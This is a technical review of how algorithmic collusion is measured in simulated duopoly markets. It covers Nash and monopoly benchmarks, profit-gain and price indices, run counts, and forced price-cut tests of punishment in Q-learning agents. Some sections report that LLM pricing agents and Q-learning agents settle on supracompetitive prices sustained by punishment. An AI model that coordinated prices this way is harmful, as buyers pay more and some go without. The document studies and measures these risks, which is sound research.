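# Measuring collusion against Nash and monopoly benchmarks in agent simulations

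## What counts as collusion, and the simulated market used to measure it

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when competing sellers let software set their prices and the software charges more than competition would allow, with no agreement between the sellers and usually no contact. Pricing software is common enough for this to matter. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, and a count of more than 130 companies selling such tools in 2021.

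Collusion is hard to detect from outside because firms rarely disclose how their software works, and an outsider who finds a high price seldom knows the sellers' costs or how buyers would have reacted to a lower one. Researchers therefore simulate a market in which software agents set prices. Because the researchers set the costs and demand, they can calculate what competing sellers would charge and what a monopolist would charge, and then see where the agents' prices fall between the two.

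### The market

Most of this work uses one small model or a close relative of it. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, say two brands of coffee. In each period both firms name a price at the same moment, buyers respond, each firm collects its profit, and the next period starts with the same two firms. A buyer takes one brand, or the other, or nothing, and the odds shift smoothly as prices move. Economists call this logit demand:

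$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}},\qquad \pi_i=(p_i-c_i)\,q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of buyers who choose firm $i$, $p_i$ its price, $a_i$ the quality of its product, $c_i$ its cost per unit and $\pi_i$ its profit. The number $a_0$ measures the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When $\mu$ is close to zero, a tiny price gap sends nearly everyone to the cheaper product.

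*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) sets quality at 2 and cost at 1 for both firms, with differentiation at 0.25 and the outside option at 0. Later researchers have reused these values, and the rest of this section depends on them.

The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither seller gains in a single period by changing its own price, given what the other charges. Setting the derivative of one firm's profit to zero gives the condition $p-c=\mu/(1-q)$. Since the firms are identical, each charges 1.473 and earns a profit of 0.223. The Nash price is above cost because some buyers prefer one brand and will pay a little extra for it.

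The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, as if one owner controlled both. The condition becomes $p-c=\mu/(1-2q)$. The only change is the 2, and it carries the economics. A separate firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and some to the option of buying nothing, and both losses hurt. An owner of both brands doesn't mind the customers who merely switch brands, so it raises the price further, to 1.925, for a profit of 0.337 per firm. (A figure caption by Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, puts the monopoly price just above 1.93; the formula gives slightly less.)

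If both firms charge 1.925, one of them can maximize its profit for a single period by cutting its price to 1.662. The table gives the solved values for each case.

| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price (each firm) | 1.473 | 47.1% | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price (each firm) | 1.925 | 36.5% | 0.337 |
| One firm cuts: the firm that cuts | 1.662 | 62.2% | 0.412 |
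| One firm cuts: the firm that does not | 1.925 | 21.7% | 0.201 |

The firm that cuts its price earns about a fifth more than before, and the other firm earns less than it would under competition. If the firms set prices only once, the monopoly price would not hold, because each firm would want to undercut the other at any shared price above 1.473.

Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, whatever the reason for it. Researchers usually report the agents' outcome as a fraction of the distance from Nash to monopoly, measured in profits (the profit gain, Δ) or prices (the price index).

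### Why repetition changes the answer

Firms that compete repeatedly can punish a price cut by charging less in later periods. Under the simplest such rule, called a grim trigger, a firm charges the monopoly price until any firm cuts its price, then charges the Nash price forever. Whether this deters a cut depends on how much a firm cares about later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.95, a unit of profit next period counts for 0.95 now, and a unit the period after counts for about 0.90.

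Write $\pi^M$ for the monopoly profit, $\pi^N$ for the Nash profit and $\pi^D$ for the profit in the period of the cut. A firm that keeps the high price earns $\pi^M$ in every period, worth $\pi^M/(1-\delta)$ in total. A firm that cuts earns $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ from then on, worth $\pi^D+\delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. The first total is at least as large as the second when

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}=\frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}\approx 0.39$$

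Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40 percent. Their agents use δ = 0.95, far above it. At that value, keeping the high price is worth 6.75 to a firm and cutting it is worth 4.65, so cutting is a mistake against a rival that punishes this way.

Permanent punishment is also much harsher than is needed to deter a price cut. If the rival returns to the Nash price for only one period and then forgives, the loss is δ times the gap between 0.3375 and 0.2229, which outweighs the gain from cutting once δ passes about 0.65. An experimenter looking for punishment in agents at δ = 0.95 therefore shouldn't expect an endless price war, because a brief one is enough. The threshold of 0.39 also doesn't apply to every high price. Under the grim trigger, holding a price of 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, takes a δ of only about 0.17, because there is less to gain by cutting from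 that price.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the sellers must not know which period is the last. If they did, they would cut their prices in that period, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Second, each seller must be able to see and remember what its rival charged, so that it can react. Even when both conditions hold, repetition makes the high price possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that charge 1.473 in every period, whatever happens, are also each doing the best they can against the other.

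### Two definitions of collusion

The grim trigger is the textbook case of collusion as Harrington (2019) defines it in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. On his definition, firms collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punishes it for departing. High prices are a result of collusion, not collusion itself. In his example, firms that successfully lobby the government for a legal minimum price get supracompetitive prices without colluding. He compares collusion to a contract without a court to enforce it. The punishment must be severe enough to make price cuts unprofitable, and it must be credible, meaning that the firms imposing it are acting in their own interest when they do.

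The definition serves a legal purpose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, covers agreements between competitors. Harrington explains that courts have almost always wanted evidence of overt communication before finding an agreement. Two programs that observe each other's prices but never exchange messages leave no such evidence, so he concludes that their collusion is currently lawful. If collusion is a property of the pricing rule, however, courts could look for that property as well as for communication.

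In 2024, Harrington proposed a looser definition with Abada, Lambin and Meylahn. They thought it was too early to define the term precisely, so they offered a broad definition for the time being: algorithmic collusion is when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes "without human design to produce those outcomes". *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) quotes and adopts this definition. Bichler and colleagues adopt it too, but add that the outcomes should persist. The argument for it is that buyers pay the same high price whatever produced it. It is also far easier to apply, since a researcher needs only the prices and the benchmarks, and doesn't need to know how the agents would have responded to a price cut.

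Each definition includes cases that the other excludes. Two learning programs that get stuck at a price of 1.80 and would not react to a price cut are colluding under the outcome definition but not under Harrington's. Two firms whose programmers each wrote a grim trigger into the software are colluding under Harrington's definition but not under the outcome definition, because humans designed the result. Most of the debate in this literature is about the stuck programs. From here on, "genuine collusion" means supracompetitive pricing sustained by a reward-punishment strategy that makes price cuts unprofitable, and "spurious collusion" means supracompetitive pricing that results from how the agents learn, with no punishment behind it.

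Calvano and colleagues agree with Harrington, for a practical reason. If a program charges too much because it never learned that a lower price earns more, its owner loses profit and will eventually replace it. The owner will keep a program that charges a high price because cutting it would reduce profit. This is a good reason to distinguish the two cases, though it assumes the firm notices the lost profit.

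### How the agents choose a price

**Q-learning agents.** A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Calvano and colleagues allow 15 possible prices, from slightly below Nash to slightly above monopoly, and let each agent remember one period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations it can find itself in (its own last price combined with its rival's). For each situation the table holds one number per price, 3,375 in all. Each number is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges that price now and prices as well as it can afterwards. Normally the agent charges the price with the highest number. With a probability that starts at 1 and fades towards zero, it picks a price at random instead, because it can learn about a price only by trying it. After each period it corrects a single entry:

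$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the price the agent charged, $\pi$ the profit it received, $s'$ the new situation and α the learning rate. With an entry of 6.00, a learning rate of 0.15, a profit of 0.30 and a best entry of 6.20 in the new situation, the updated entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. The agent has no concept of a rival, a cartel or a price war. If it learns not to cut its price, that is because low prices kept leading to situations with poor entries. It learns slowly because each period updates only one entry out of thousands, and the rival is changing too. The researchers treat a run as finished when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods, which usually takes from several hundred thousand to several million periods.

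**LLM pricing agents.** A large language model can read a sales history and propose a price without such training. Fish and colleagues put these models into the same market, but varied the currency units of prices and multiplied quantities by 100 to make the figures look natural. Each period, a program sends the model a prompt giving its goal (maximise the user's profit in the long run), the unit cost and a price it should not exceed. The prompt also includes all prices and the firm's own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, along with any plans and insights the model wrote down in the previous period. The model explains its reasoning, writes new plans and insights, and sets a price. Each call to the model starts afresh, so these notes and the history are its only memory. It isn't told the demand formula or that its competitor is software. A run lasts 300 periods. The main experiment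 doesn't specify δ, so the agent's patience depends on how the model interprets "in the long run", and the threshold of 0.39 is only a rough guide to what it could sustain. The agent does leave a written record of its reasons, unlike an agent that stores only a table of numbers.

### What else could produce a high price

If two agents settle at a price of 1.80, genuine collusion would explain it, but so would several other things. Researchers still disagree about which of these explanations the published results support.

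Failed or noisy learning can produce high prices without collusion. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore what the competitor charges. When both sellers happen to raise prices together, each loses few customers, concludes that buyers hardly care about price, and keeps its price up. In three simulated runs of the same set-up, with a standard amount of experimentation, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. With enough continued experimentation, prices converge to Nash. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model with short-sighted sellers and no punishment strategies in which learning errors make prices climb to the collusive level, collapse and later climb again. These sellers are not enforcing high prices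 on each other, and one who tested a lower price properly would find it more profitable.

Researchers also tend to use the same program for both sellers, and identical programs may behave alike. Bichler and colleagues tested simpler learning algorithms called bandits, which track how much profit each price has earned but keep no record of what the rival did. High prices lasted only when every seller ran the same version of certain algorithms, chiefly UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB makes no random choices, so two copies can try the same prices in the same periods, and each then learns mostly how a high price performs when the rival's price is also high. When the researchers mixed different algorithms, prices soon fell to the Nash level. Two copies of one language model reading mirror-image histories could plausibly match each other's prices in a similar way, without any threat.

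Agents can also raise their joint profit through legitimate cooperation, such as sharing a delivery route or passing on information that prevents waste. A measure based only on joint profit can't distinguish this from a cartel. The two-firm logit market avoids this problem because agents control only price, so every gain above Nash comes from buyers. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price increases the share of buyers who go without from about 6 percent to 27 percent, and those who still buy pay 0.45 more per unit. In simulations where agents can do more than set a price, researchers need to check whether the gain came at someone else's expense.

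## Price and profit indices: what they measure and where they mislead

Researchers use several versions of the index that places agents between Nash and monopoly, and the versions can disagree widely about the same prices.

### The formulas

The most common version is the profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues write as

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm over the periods measured, $\pi^N$ the Nash profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. In the standard duopoly the denominator is 0.337 − 0.223, or about 0.115. A run scores 0 if the firms earn what competitors would earn and 1 if they earn what a monopolist would.

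The same formula works for one firm at a time, with that firm's own profit and its own two benchmarks:

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\bar\pi_i-\pi_i^N}{\pi_i^M-\pi_i^N}$$

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) reports the index both per firm and for the whole market, and uses the symbol Δ only for the per-firm version. If the firms are identical, the market index is the average of the per-firm indices.

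The price index, $(\bar p-p^N)/(p^M-p^N)$, uses prices instead of profits. Some researchers leave out the monopoly benchmark and report the percentage above Nash, which is $(\bar p-p^N)/p^N$ for prices or $(\bar\pi-\pi^N)/\pi^N$ for profits.

The formula behind a reported Δ is worth checking. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), for example, Δ is an index of how intensely simulated traders trade, while the pricing experiment has a separate price index.

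### Computing the benchmarks

For two identical firms, the equations in the previous section can be solved almost by hand for both benchmarks. More complex markets need a numerical search. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) finds the monopoly prices with an optimiser that adjusts all prices together until total profit stops rising. To find the Nash prices, Tian starts from random values, moves each firm to its best price given the other's, and repeats until no price changes by more than a hundred-millionth. In the standard duopoly, if both firms start at 1.925, their prices fall to 1.662, 1.555, 1.508, 1.488 and 1.479, and converge to 1.473.

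The monopoly benchmark is easier to get wrong than the Nash benchmark because it assumes a single firm that owns both products. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead drops the rival product from the demand formula and maximises profit on the remaining one. In the standard duopoly, that calculation gives a price of 1.80 instead of 1.925. Two firms that both charged 1.80 would have a price index of about 1 against the single-product benchmark and 0.73 against the joint one. The error is larger for profits. A monopolist whose product faces no rival earns 0.552, and using that figure as $\pi^M$ would give a perfect two-firm cartel a profit gain of only 0.35 rather than 1.

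In some simulated markets the firms choose quantities, and the price follows from total output. The profit gain needs no change there. The counterpart of the price index runs in the opposite direction, because a cartel restricts output:

$$\frac{Q^N-Q}{Q^N-Q^M}$$

Suppose the price equals 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms each produce 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium and 1/4 in a cartel. If each produces 0.30, the quantity index is 0.40. Each firm then earns 0.120, compared with 0.111 at Nash and 0.125 in the cartel, so the profit gain is 0.64. The same gap between the two measures appears in markets where firms set prices.

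### Why the price index and the profit gain disagree

Here are three outcomes in the standard duopoly, with the numbers solved from the demand formula.

| Prices | Price index | Profit of each firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| One at 1.50, one at 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.374 and 0.136 | 0.28 |
| Both at 2.10 | 1.39 | 0.315 | 0.80 |

When both firms charge 1.70, the price is halfway between the benchmarks, but they already collect 71 percent of the extra profit. If both firms raise their prices together from the Nash level, few buyers leave, because switching to the other brand no longer saves money, and everyone who stays pays more. As the price approaches 1.925, more buyers give up on both brands, and the lost sales offset more of the gain from the higher margin. The two effects balance exactly at the monopoly price, so the profit curve is flat there.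 Raising the price from 1.473 to 1.70 adds 0.081 to each firm's profit, while the equally large increase from 1.70 to 1.925 adds only 0.033. The profit gain is therefore always higher than the price index when both firms charge the same price between the benchmarks, which can make prices seem closer to the monopoly level than they are. For example, a profit gain of 0.85 corresponds to a shared price of about 1.77 and a price index of 0.65.

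When one firm charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, the average price is still 1.70, but about 75 percent of buyers choose the cheaper brand and only 15 percent the more expensive one, so the average price buyers pay is 1.57. The cheaper firm earns more than it would in a cartel, with a per-firm profit gain of 1.32, and the more expensive firm earns much less than it would under competition, with a gain of −0.76. The average gain of 0.28 doesn't show that one firm is taking the other's customers.

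*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives the example of gains of (0.1, 0.1), (0, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3), which all average 0.1 although the agents behave quite differently. It therefore combines the per-firm gains using a generalised mean with exponent 0.5, which averages their square roots and squares the result. Two gains of 0.1 still give 0.1, but 0 and 0.2 now give 0.05. A negative gain has no real square root, so that case needs a separate rule. An experiment can also miss an effect if it reports only a market-wide profit gain. Tian had one language model repeatedly rewrite the strategic advice that two LLM pricing agents shared. Total profit did not change significantly over three rounds of rewriting, but each agent's profit moved closer to its own monopoly level (p = 0.03).

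When both firms charge 2.10, they are above the monopoly price and would each earn more if both charged less. They earn the same as they would at a shared price of 1.74, so the profit gain can't distinguish the two prices. At a shared price of 2.35, each firm's profit is back to the Nash level of 0.223 and the profit gain is zero, even though prices are 60 percent above Nash and the price index is 1.94. A researcher who looked only at profits would call that market competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares five learning algorithms on both price and profit metrics and concludes that the two are needed together.

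Negative values also need careful interpretation. In the standard duopoly, a firm that sells at cost earns nothing, which is a profit gain of −1.95. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports an average of −2.20 for two copies of the small open model Llama-3.1 8B, which means that the agents lost money on average. A sensible competitor never sells below cost, so this result reflects bad pricing rather than very strong competition.

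### What Calvano and colleagues found

Calvano and colleagues tested two Q-learning agents with 100 values of the learning rate and 100 speeds at which random experimentation faded. For each of the 10,000 combinations, they ran 1,000 sessions, or complete runs, and measured profit after the agents had settled. The average profit gain lay between 70 and 90 percent across these combinations. If both agents charged the same steady price, gains in this range would correspond to prices of roughly 1.70 to 1.80.

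In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the profit gain averaged 0.85, but only 28 percent of sessions ended with both agents charging the same constant price. In another 37 percent, each agent's price was constant but the two prices differed. In the rest, the agents cycled through two or more price pairs.

The profit gain fell from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Economists expect this, since collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group. But part of the fall comes from how the agents learn. A Q-learning agent with one rival has 3,375 entries to fill in its Q-table. With two rivals it has around 50,000, and with three more than 750,000, yet experimentation faded at the same speed in every case. When three agents were given more time to experiment and their learning was slowed to match, the profit gain rose from 64 to 75 percent.

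Calvano and colleagues also lowered the second firm's unit cost from 1 to 0.25, and the profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They suspect that at least part of this decline comes from the benchmark, not from unequal firms finding it harder to coordinate. Joint profit is highest when the efficient firm serves nearly all buyers. At a cost of 0.25, the formulas give the inefficient firm about 4 percent of buyers under joint monopoly, down from 27 percent at Nash, and its profit falls from 0.093 to 0.054. It would accept this only if the other firm compensated it, and the agents have no way to make payments. They instead settled on prices that favoured the inefficient firm, whose profit relative to its own Nash profit was 44 percent higher than the efficient firm's.

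The per-firm formula also fails in this case. The inefficient firm's monopoly profit is below its Nash profit, so the denominator of its $\Delta_i$ is negative, and its index falls as its profit rises above the Nash level.

### Errors from the price grid

Q-learning agents choose from a list of prices, which may not include the Nash price. In the standard set-up there are 15 prices about 0.04 apart, and the Nash price of 1.473 falls between the second (1.467) and the third (1.505). Two agents that learned to compete as fully as the list allows might both settle at 1.505. Calvano and colleagues calculate that this alone gives a profit gain of about 12 percent. If both settled at 1.467, the profit gain would be −2 percent. A reported profit gain of 10 percent in this set-up is therefore not evidence of collusion.

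The range of the price list matters even more. Because the list runs from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price, agents that pick prices at random also average halfway between the two benchmarks. Their profit gain, by the demand formula, is about 0.50 as well. Eschenbaum and colleagues use a wider list, extending past 2.62, because it has to serve several versions of the market. Agents choosing from it at random would average about 2.05, which is a price index of about 1.27 in the standard duopoly. An index near one half can therefore come from agents that have learned nothing, and most studies would benefit from a comparison with random pricing on the same list.

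Calvano and colleagues tested how much their own figure depends on such choices, with costs and demand unchanged:

| Change to the standard set-up | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| 15 prices over a range extended at both ends | 0.76 |
| 15 prices, lowest just below cost | 0.61 |
| 50 prices over the standard range | 0.71 |
| 100 prices over the standard range | 0.70 |
| Very optimistic starting estimates, no random experimentation | 0.98 |

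Prices are high in every row, but the 85 percent figure does not hold in all of them, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a property of Q-learning or of the market.

### Errors from the averaging window

An index also depends on which periods the researcher averages. Early in a run, Q-learning agents price mostly at random, and this alone makes the profit gain start high. Calvano and colleagues avoid this by measuring only after the agents settle.

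LLM pricing agents have no such settling point, and researchers average over different periods. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, averages periods 251 to 300 of a 300-period run, while Lee and Park average profit across rounds. Suppose two agents charge the Nash price for 200 periods and 1.70 for the last 100. Their profit gain is 0.71 over the final 50 periods and 0.24 over the whole run. Both results are valid, but only the second includes what the agents earned before they raised their prices.

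When agents learn slowly, the long-run profit gain can differ greatly from the gain in discounted profit. In the main setting of Calvano and colleagues, the agents needed more than 1.5 million periods on average to settle. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 100 periods makes up less than 1 percent of the value of a constant profit stream, measured from the start. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel find in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. Their objection weakens the claim that a firm would choose such an algorithm to earn the long-run profit, though the measure of that profit is still correct. Calvano and colleagues had already acknowledged the slow learning in 2020, and assumed that firms would train their software before using it.

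Price cycles create a smaller problem. If one firm charges 1.50 while the other charges 1.90, and they swap every period, each firm's average price is 1.70, a price neither ever charges. The price index is then 0.50, but the profit gain is 0.28. The averaging window should also cover whole cycles. Among the Q-learning sessions, the profit gain was 0.86 with constant prices, 0.85 with two-period cycles and 0.79 with longer cycles. Other designs produce more cycling. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion: Q-learning under sequential pricing*, found that agents increasingly ended in asymmetric cycles above the competitive level as he let them choose from more prices.

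### Benchmarks that move or cannot be reached

Both benchmarks change with the number of firms. Lee and Park give a Nash price of about 1.37 and a monopoly price of about 2.00 for three firms with otherwise standard values. The Nash price falls with a third firm because each firm has more rivals to lose customers to. The monopoly price rises because an owner of three brands keeps more of the buyers who leave any one of them. Three firms that all charge 1.473, the Nash price for two firms, have a profit gain of 0.24 against the three-firm benchmarks. A researcher who kept the two-firm benchmarks would report a price index of zero and a profit gain of about −0.62, which is negative because three firms share the buyers that two shared before.

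Changes over time cause the same problem. If costs and prices rise during a run, the benchmarks shift too. *Impact of Price Inflation* proposes an adjusted measure that splits a change in Δ into the part due to inflation and the part due to the agents' cooperation.

Sometimes self-interested firms cannot reach the monopoly benchmark. Calvano and colleagues use it because their agents are patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. Under a grim trigger, firms with a discount factor of 0.17 could sustain a price of only about 1.70, which limits their profit gain to 0.71 even if they collude as fully as that threat allows. Unequal firms without side payments face a similar limit. A profit gain below 1 may therefore mean either that the agents coordinated imperfectly or that no higher gain was possible.

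### Percentages above Nash

A percentage above Nash is easy to understand and doesn't mislead within one market, but it can reverse the result of a comparison between markets. The table converts the profit gains reported by Calvano and colleagues into percentages above Nash, using benchmarks solved from the demand formula.

| Firms | Nash price | Monopoly price | Profit gain | Profit above Nash | Most a cartel could add |
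|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.85 | 44% | 51% |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.64 | 69% | 108% |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.56 | 82% | 147% |

As the number of firms grows, collusion appears to weaken when measured by the profit gain but to strengthen when measured by the percentage increase over Nash profit. The agents' behaviour is the same in both columns. The percentage rises because Nash profit per firm falls from 0.223 to 0.081, so a similar amount of extra profit is a larger percentage of it. A low percentage can also reflect full collusion, since a perfect cartel in the quantity-setting example above earns only 12.5 percent more than competing firms.

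Percentages of price can also mislead. If we add 10 to both the cost and the quality of every product, buyers behave exactly as before and every profit stays the same. But the monopoly price goes from 31 percent above Nash to 4 percent above, because both prices are now 10 higher. The price index doesn't change, and it doesn't depend on the currency either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* explains that multiplying every money value in the market by the same number leaves the index of each equilibrium unchanged.

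The percentage above Nash profit is undefined in the simplest textbook market, where products are identical and buyers all go to the cheapest seller. The Nash price there equals cost, so Nash profit is zero and calculating the percentage would mean dividing by zero. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a version of this market.

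The profit gain is an imperfect basis for comparison, though it does account for how much the firms could have gained. A profit gain of 0.64 among three firms and one of 0.85 between two are fractions of different potential gains.

### How many runs are enough

A single run is one observation, however many prices it produces. If two agents get stuck at 1.78, they will charge 1.78 for the next 100,000 periods, and those periods add no information beyond the first. The uncertainty is about where a new pair of agents would end up, so the right procedure is to reduce each run to one number and compute statistics across runs.

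Garra repeats Fish and colleagues' experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1, using two wordings of the prompt, one of which reminds the agent that a lower price can increase sales. He runs each wording 21 times. The two firms set 2,100 prices per wording over the last 50 periods of these runs, but Garra averages the prices within each run and bases his tests on the 21 averages. If prices within a run hardly varied, treating all 2,100 as independent would have made his margins of error about ten times too small.

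The next table shows what can be concluded from a given number of runs. The first two margin columns give 95 percent intervals around an average profit gain. One assumes the standard deviation between runs that Calvano and colleagues found for Q-learning (0.11), and the other assumes the one that Lee and Park found for three GPT-5 agents under one prompt (0.45). The last column gives the highest plausible frequency of an outcome that never appeared in any run.

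| Runs | Margin, spread 0.11 | Margin, spread 0.45 | Could still happen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.28 | ±1.12 | 63% of runs |
| 20 | ±0.05 | ±0.21 | 14% of runs |
| 1,000 | ±0.007 | ±0.03 | 0.3% of runs |

Lee and Park ran each model three times per prompt in their three-firm market, which is enough to show that an outcome is possible but little more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41 under one prompt with a standard deviation of 0.69. That gives a margin of error of ±1.7, which is wider than the distance between competition and monopoly. Their ranking of the leading models is therefore weak evidence, but the gap between those models and the ones that earned less than the Nash profit is large enough to take seriously.

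Around 20 runs are enough to detect a large difference between two conditions. Garra found prices above Nash in 76 percent of runs with one wording and 29 percent with the other, and the difference in average price was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00006). Twenty runs are less useful for estimating how high prices are within one condition. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports a price index of 0.82 with a margin of 0.25 for two agents based on the small model Mistral-7B, compared with 0.75 the first time the experiment was done. The two results agree, but each is compatible with anything from a moderate markup to full monopoly pricing.

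With 1,000 runs the average is precise, and the researcher can also look at the whole distribution, which is often more informative. A mean of 0.5 might come from runs that all ended near 0.5 or from a mixture of competitive and monopolistic ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) plots the profit gain of 100 separate runs for this reason, and notes that averaging usually hides how unstable deep reinforcement learning is. However, running more sessions with one list of prices makes the result more precise only for that list. Calvano and colleagues found that the same algorithm's profit gain varied between 0.61 and 0.98 when they changed the list or the starting estimates.

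### Why prices are high

If a researcher uses correct benchmarks, a fine price list, a sensible window and 1,000 runs, and finds a profit gain (Δ) of 0.85, the sellers' prices are clearly supracompetitive. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) goes further, claiming that profits above the Nash level "are only achievable with collusion between firms" and treating Δ as a measure of the amount of collusion. That claim is nearly a matter of definition if collusion is defined by outcomes, but it is false for genuine collusion, since the sellers that Wu and Zeevi studied ignored their competitors altogether and still sometimes ended near the collusive price.

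A reader can also mistake a low profit gain for an absence of collusion. Two agents that hold a price of 1.55 because each would punish the other for cutting it are colluding in Harrington's sense, but their profit gain is only 0.27, which is lower than that of agents picking prices at random from the standard list.

Every index in this section uses only the prices the agents charged or the resulting profits. As long as neither agent cuts its price, a pair that would answer a cut with a price war can therefore have the same index as a pair that would not react.

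## Forced price cuts: testing for punishment in Q-learning agents

To find out how an agent would respond to a price cut, researchers force its rival to make one and watch what happens.

### How the test works

Calvano and colleagues ran this test in the standard duopoly. Call the agent whose price the experimenter cuts A, and its rival B.

1. Both agents learn until they have settled.
2. The experimenter overrides A's price for one period. In the main version, A charges the price that earns it the most in that period, given B's current price.
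3. From the next period on, both agents follow the rules they have learned.
4. The experimenter adds up A's discounted profit after the cut and compares it with what A would have earned without the cut.

Let $p^*$ be the price at which both agents have settled, $p^d$ the forced price, and $p_{A,t}$ and $p_{B,t}$ the prices in period $t$, where the cut happens in period 1. The cut is unprofitable for A when

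$$\pi_A(p^d,p^*)-\pi_A(p^*,p^*)\;<\;\sum_{t=2}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}\left[\pi_A(p^*,p^*)-\pi_A(p_{A,t},p_{B,t})\right]$$

The left side is what A gains in the period of the cut, and the right side is what it loses afterwards. If the agents have settled into a price cycle, the experimenter starts from each point of the cycle in turn and averages the results.

In this example, the price path is invented and the profits come from the demand formula. Both agents have settled at 1.78, and A's best price for a single period is 1.61. After the cut, both agents charge 1.54, then raise their prices back in equal steps.

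| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | Discounted change from no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | −0.069 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.272 | −0.046 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.292 | −0.026 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 0.310 | −0.011 |
| 6 onwards | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0 |

The cut lowers A's total earnings by 0.120, or 1.9 percent of the 6.46 it would otherwise have earned. In the single period at 1.54 alone, A loses more than twice what it gained.

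### What happened after the cuts

More than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. When both agents had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, B lowered its price by about 13 percent in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Prices mostly recovered within five to seven periods, and A lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average. Because that profit is summed over many periods, even a 3 percent loss, or 0.19 out of 6.46, is about six times what A gained from the cut.

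These figures describe the 28 percent of sessions in which both agents settled on the same constant price. The results are slightly weaker for the baseline experiment as a whole, where a cut to A's best single-period price was unprofitable in 92 to 94 percent of sessions (Calvano and colleagues, online appendix).

B's response depended strongly on the starting price but only slightly on the size of the forced cut. The next table gives the range of average responses over all sizes of cut, with reply prices calculated from the percentages.

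| Shared price before the cut | B's reduction | B's price after it | Periods until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4–8% | 1.49–1.56 | 4.3–5.2 |
| 1.70 | 9–10% | 1.53–1.55 | 5.4–5.6 |
| 1.78 | 12–13% | 1.55–1.56 | 5.6–5.9 |
| 1.85 | 15–17% | 1.54–1.58 | 6.2–6.7 |
| 1.93 | 16–20% | 1.55–1.62 | 6.0–7.1 |

B's price falls to around 1.55 almost regardless of where it started. This is above the Nash price of 1.473, so the punishment is milder than a grim trigger, and it is also temporary. Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger. They explain that random experimentation during training would eventually have set one off and trapped both agents at low prices. In 92 percent of sessions, prices eventually returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible situations.

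The appendix also repeats the forced cut in other versions of the market:

| Market | Profit gain | B's reduction | Cuts that were unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.85 | 13% | 94% |
| Three firms | 0.64 | 8% | 88% |
| Four firms | 0.56 | 8% | 90% |
| Two firms, large random swings in demand | 0.70 | 13% | 84% |
| Two firms, a third enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | 0.6% | 43% |

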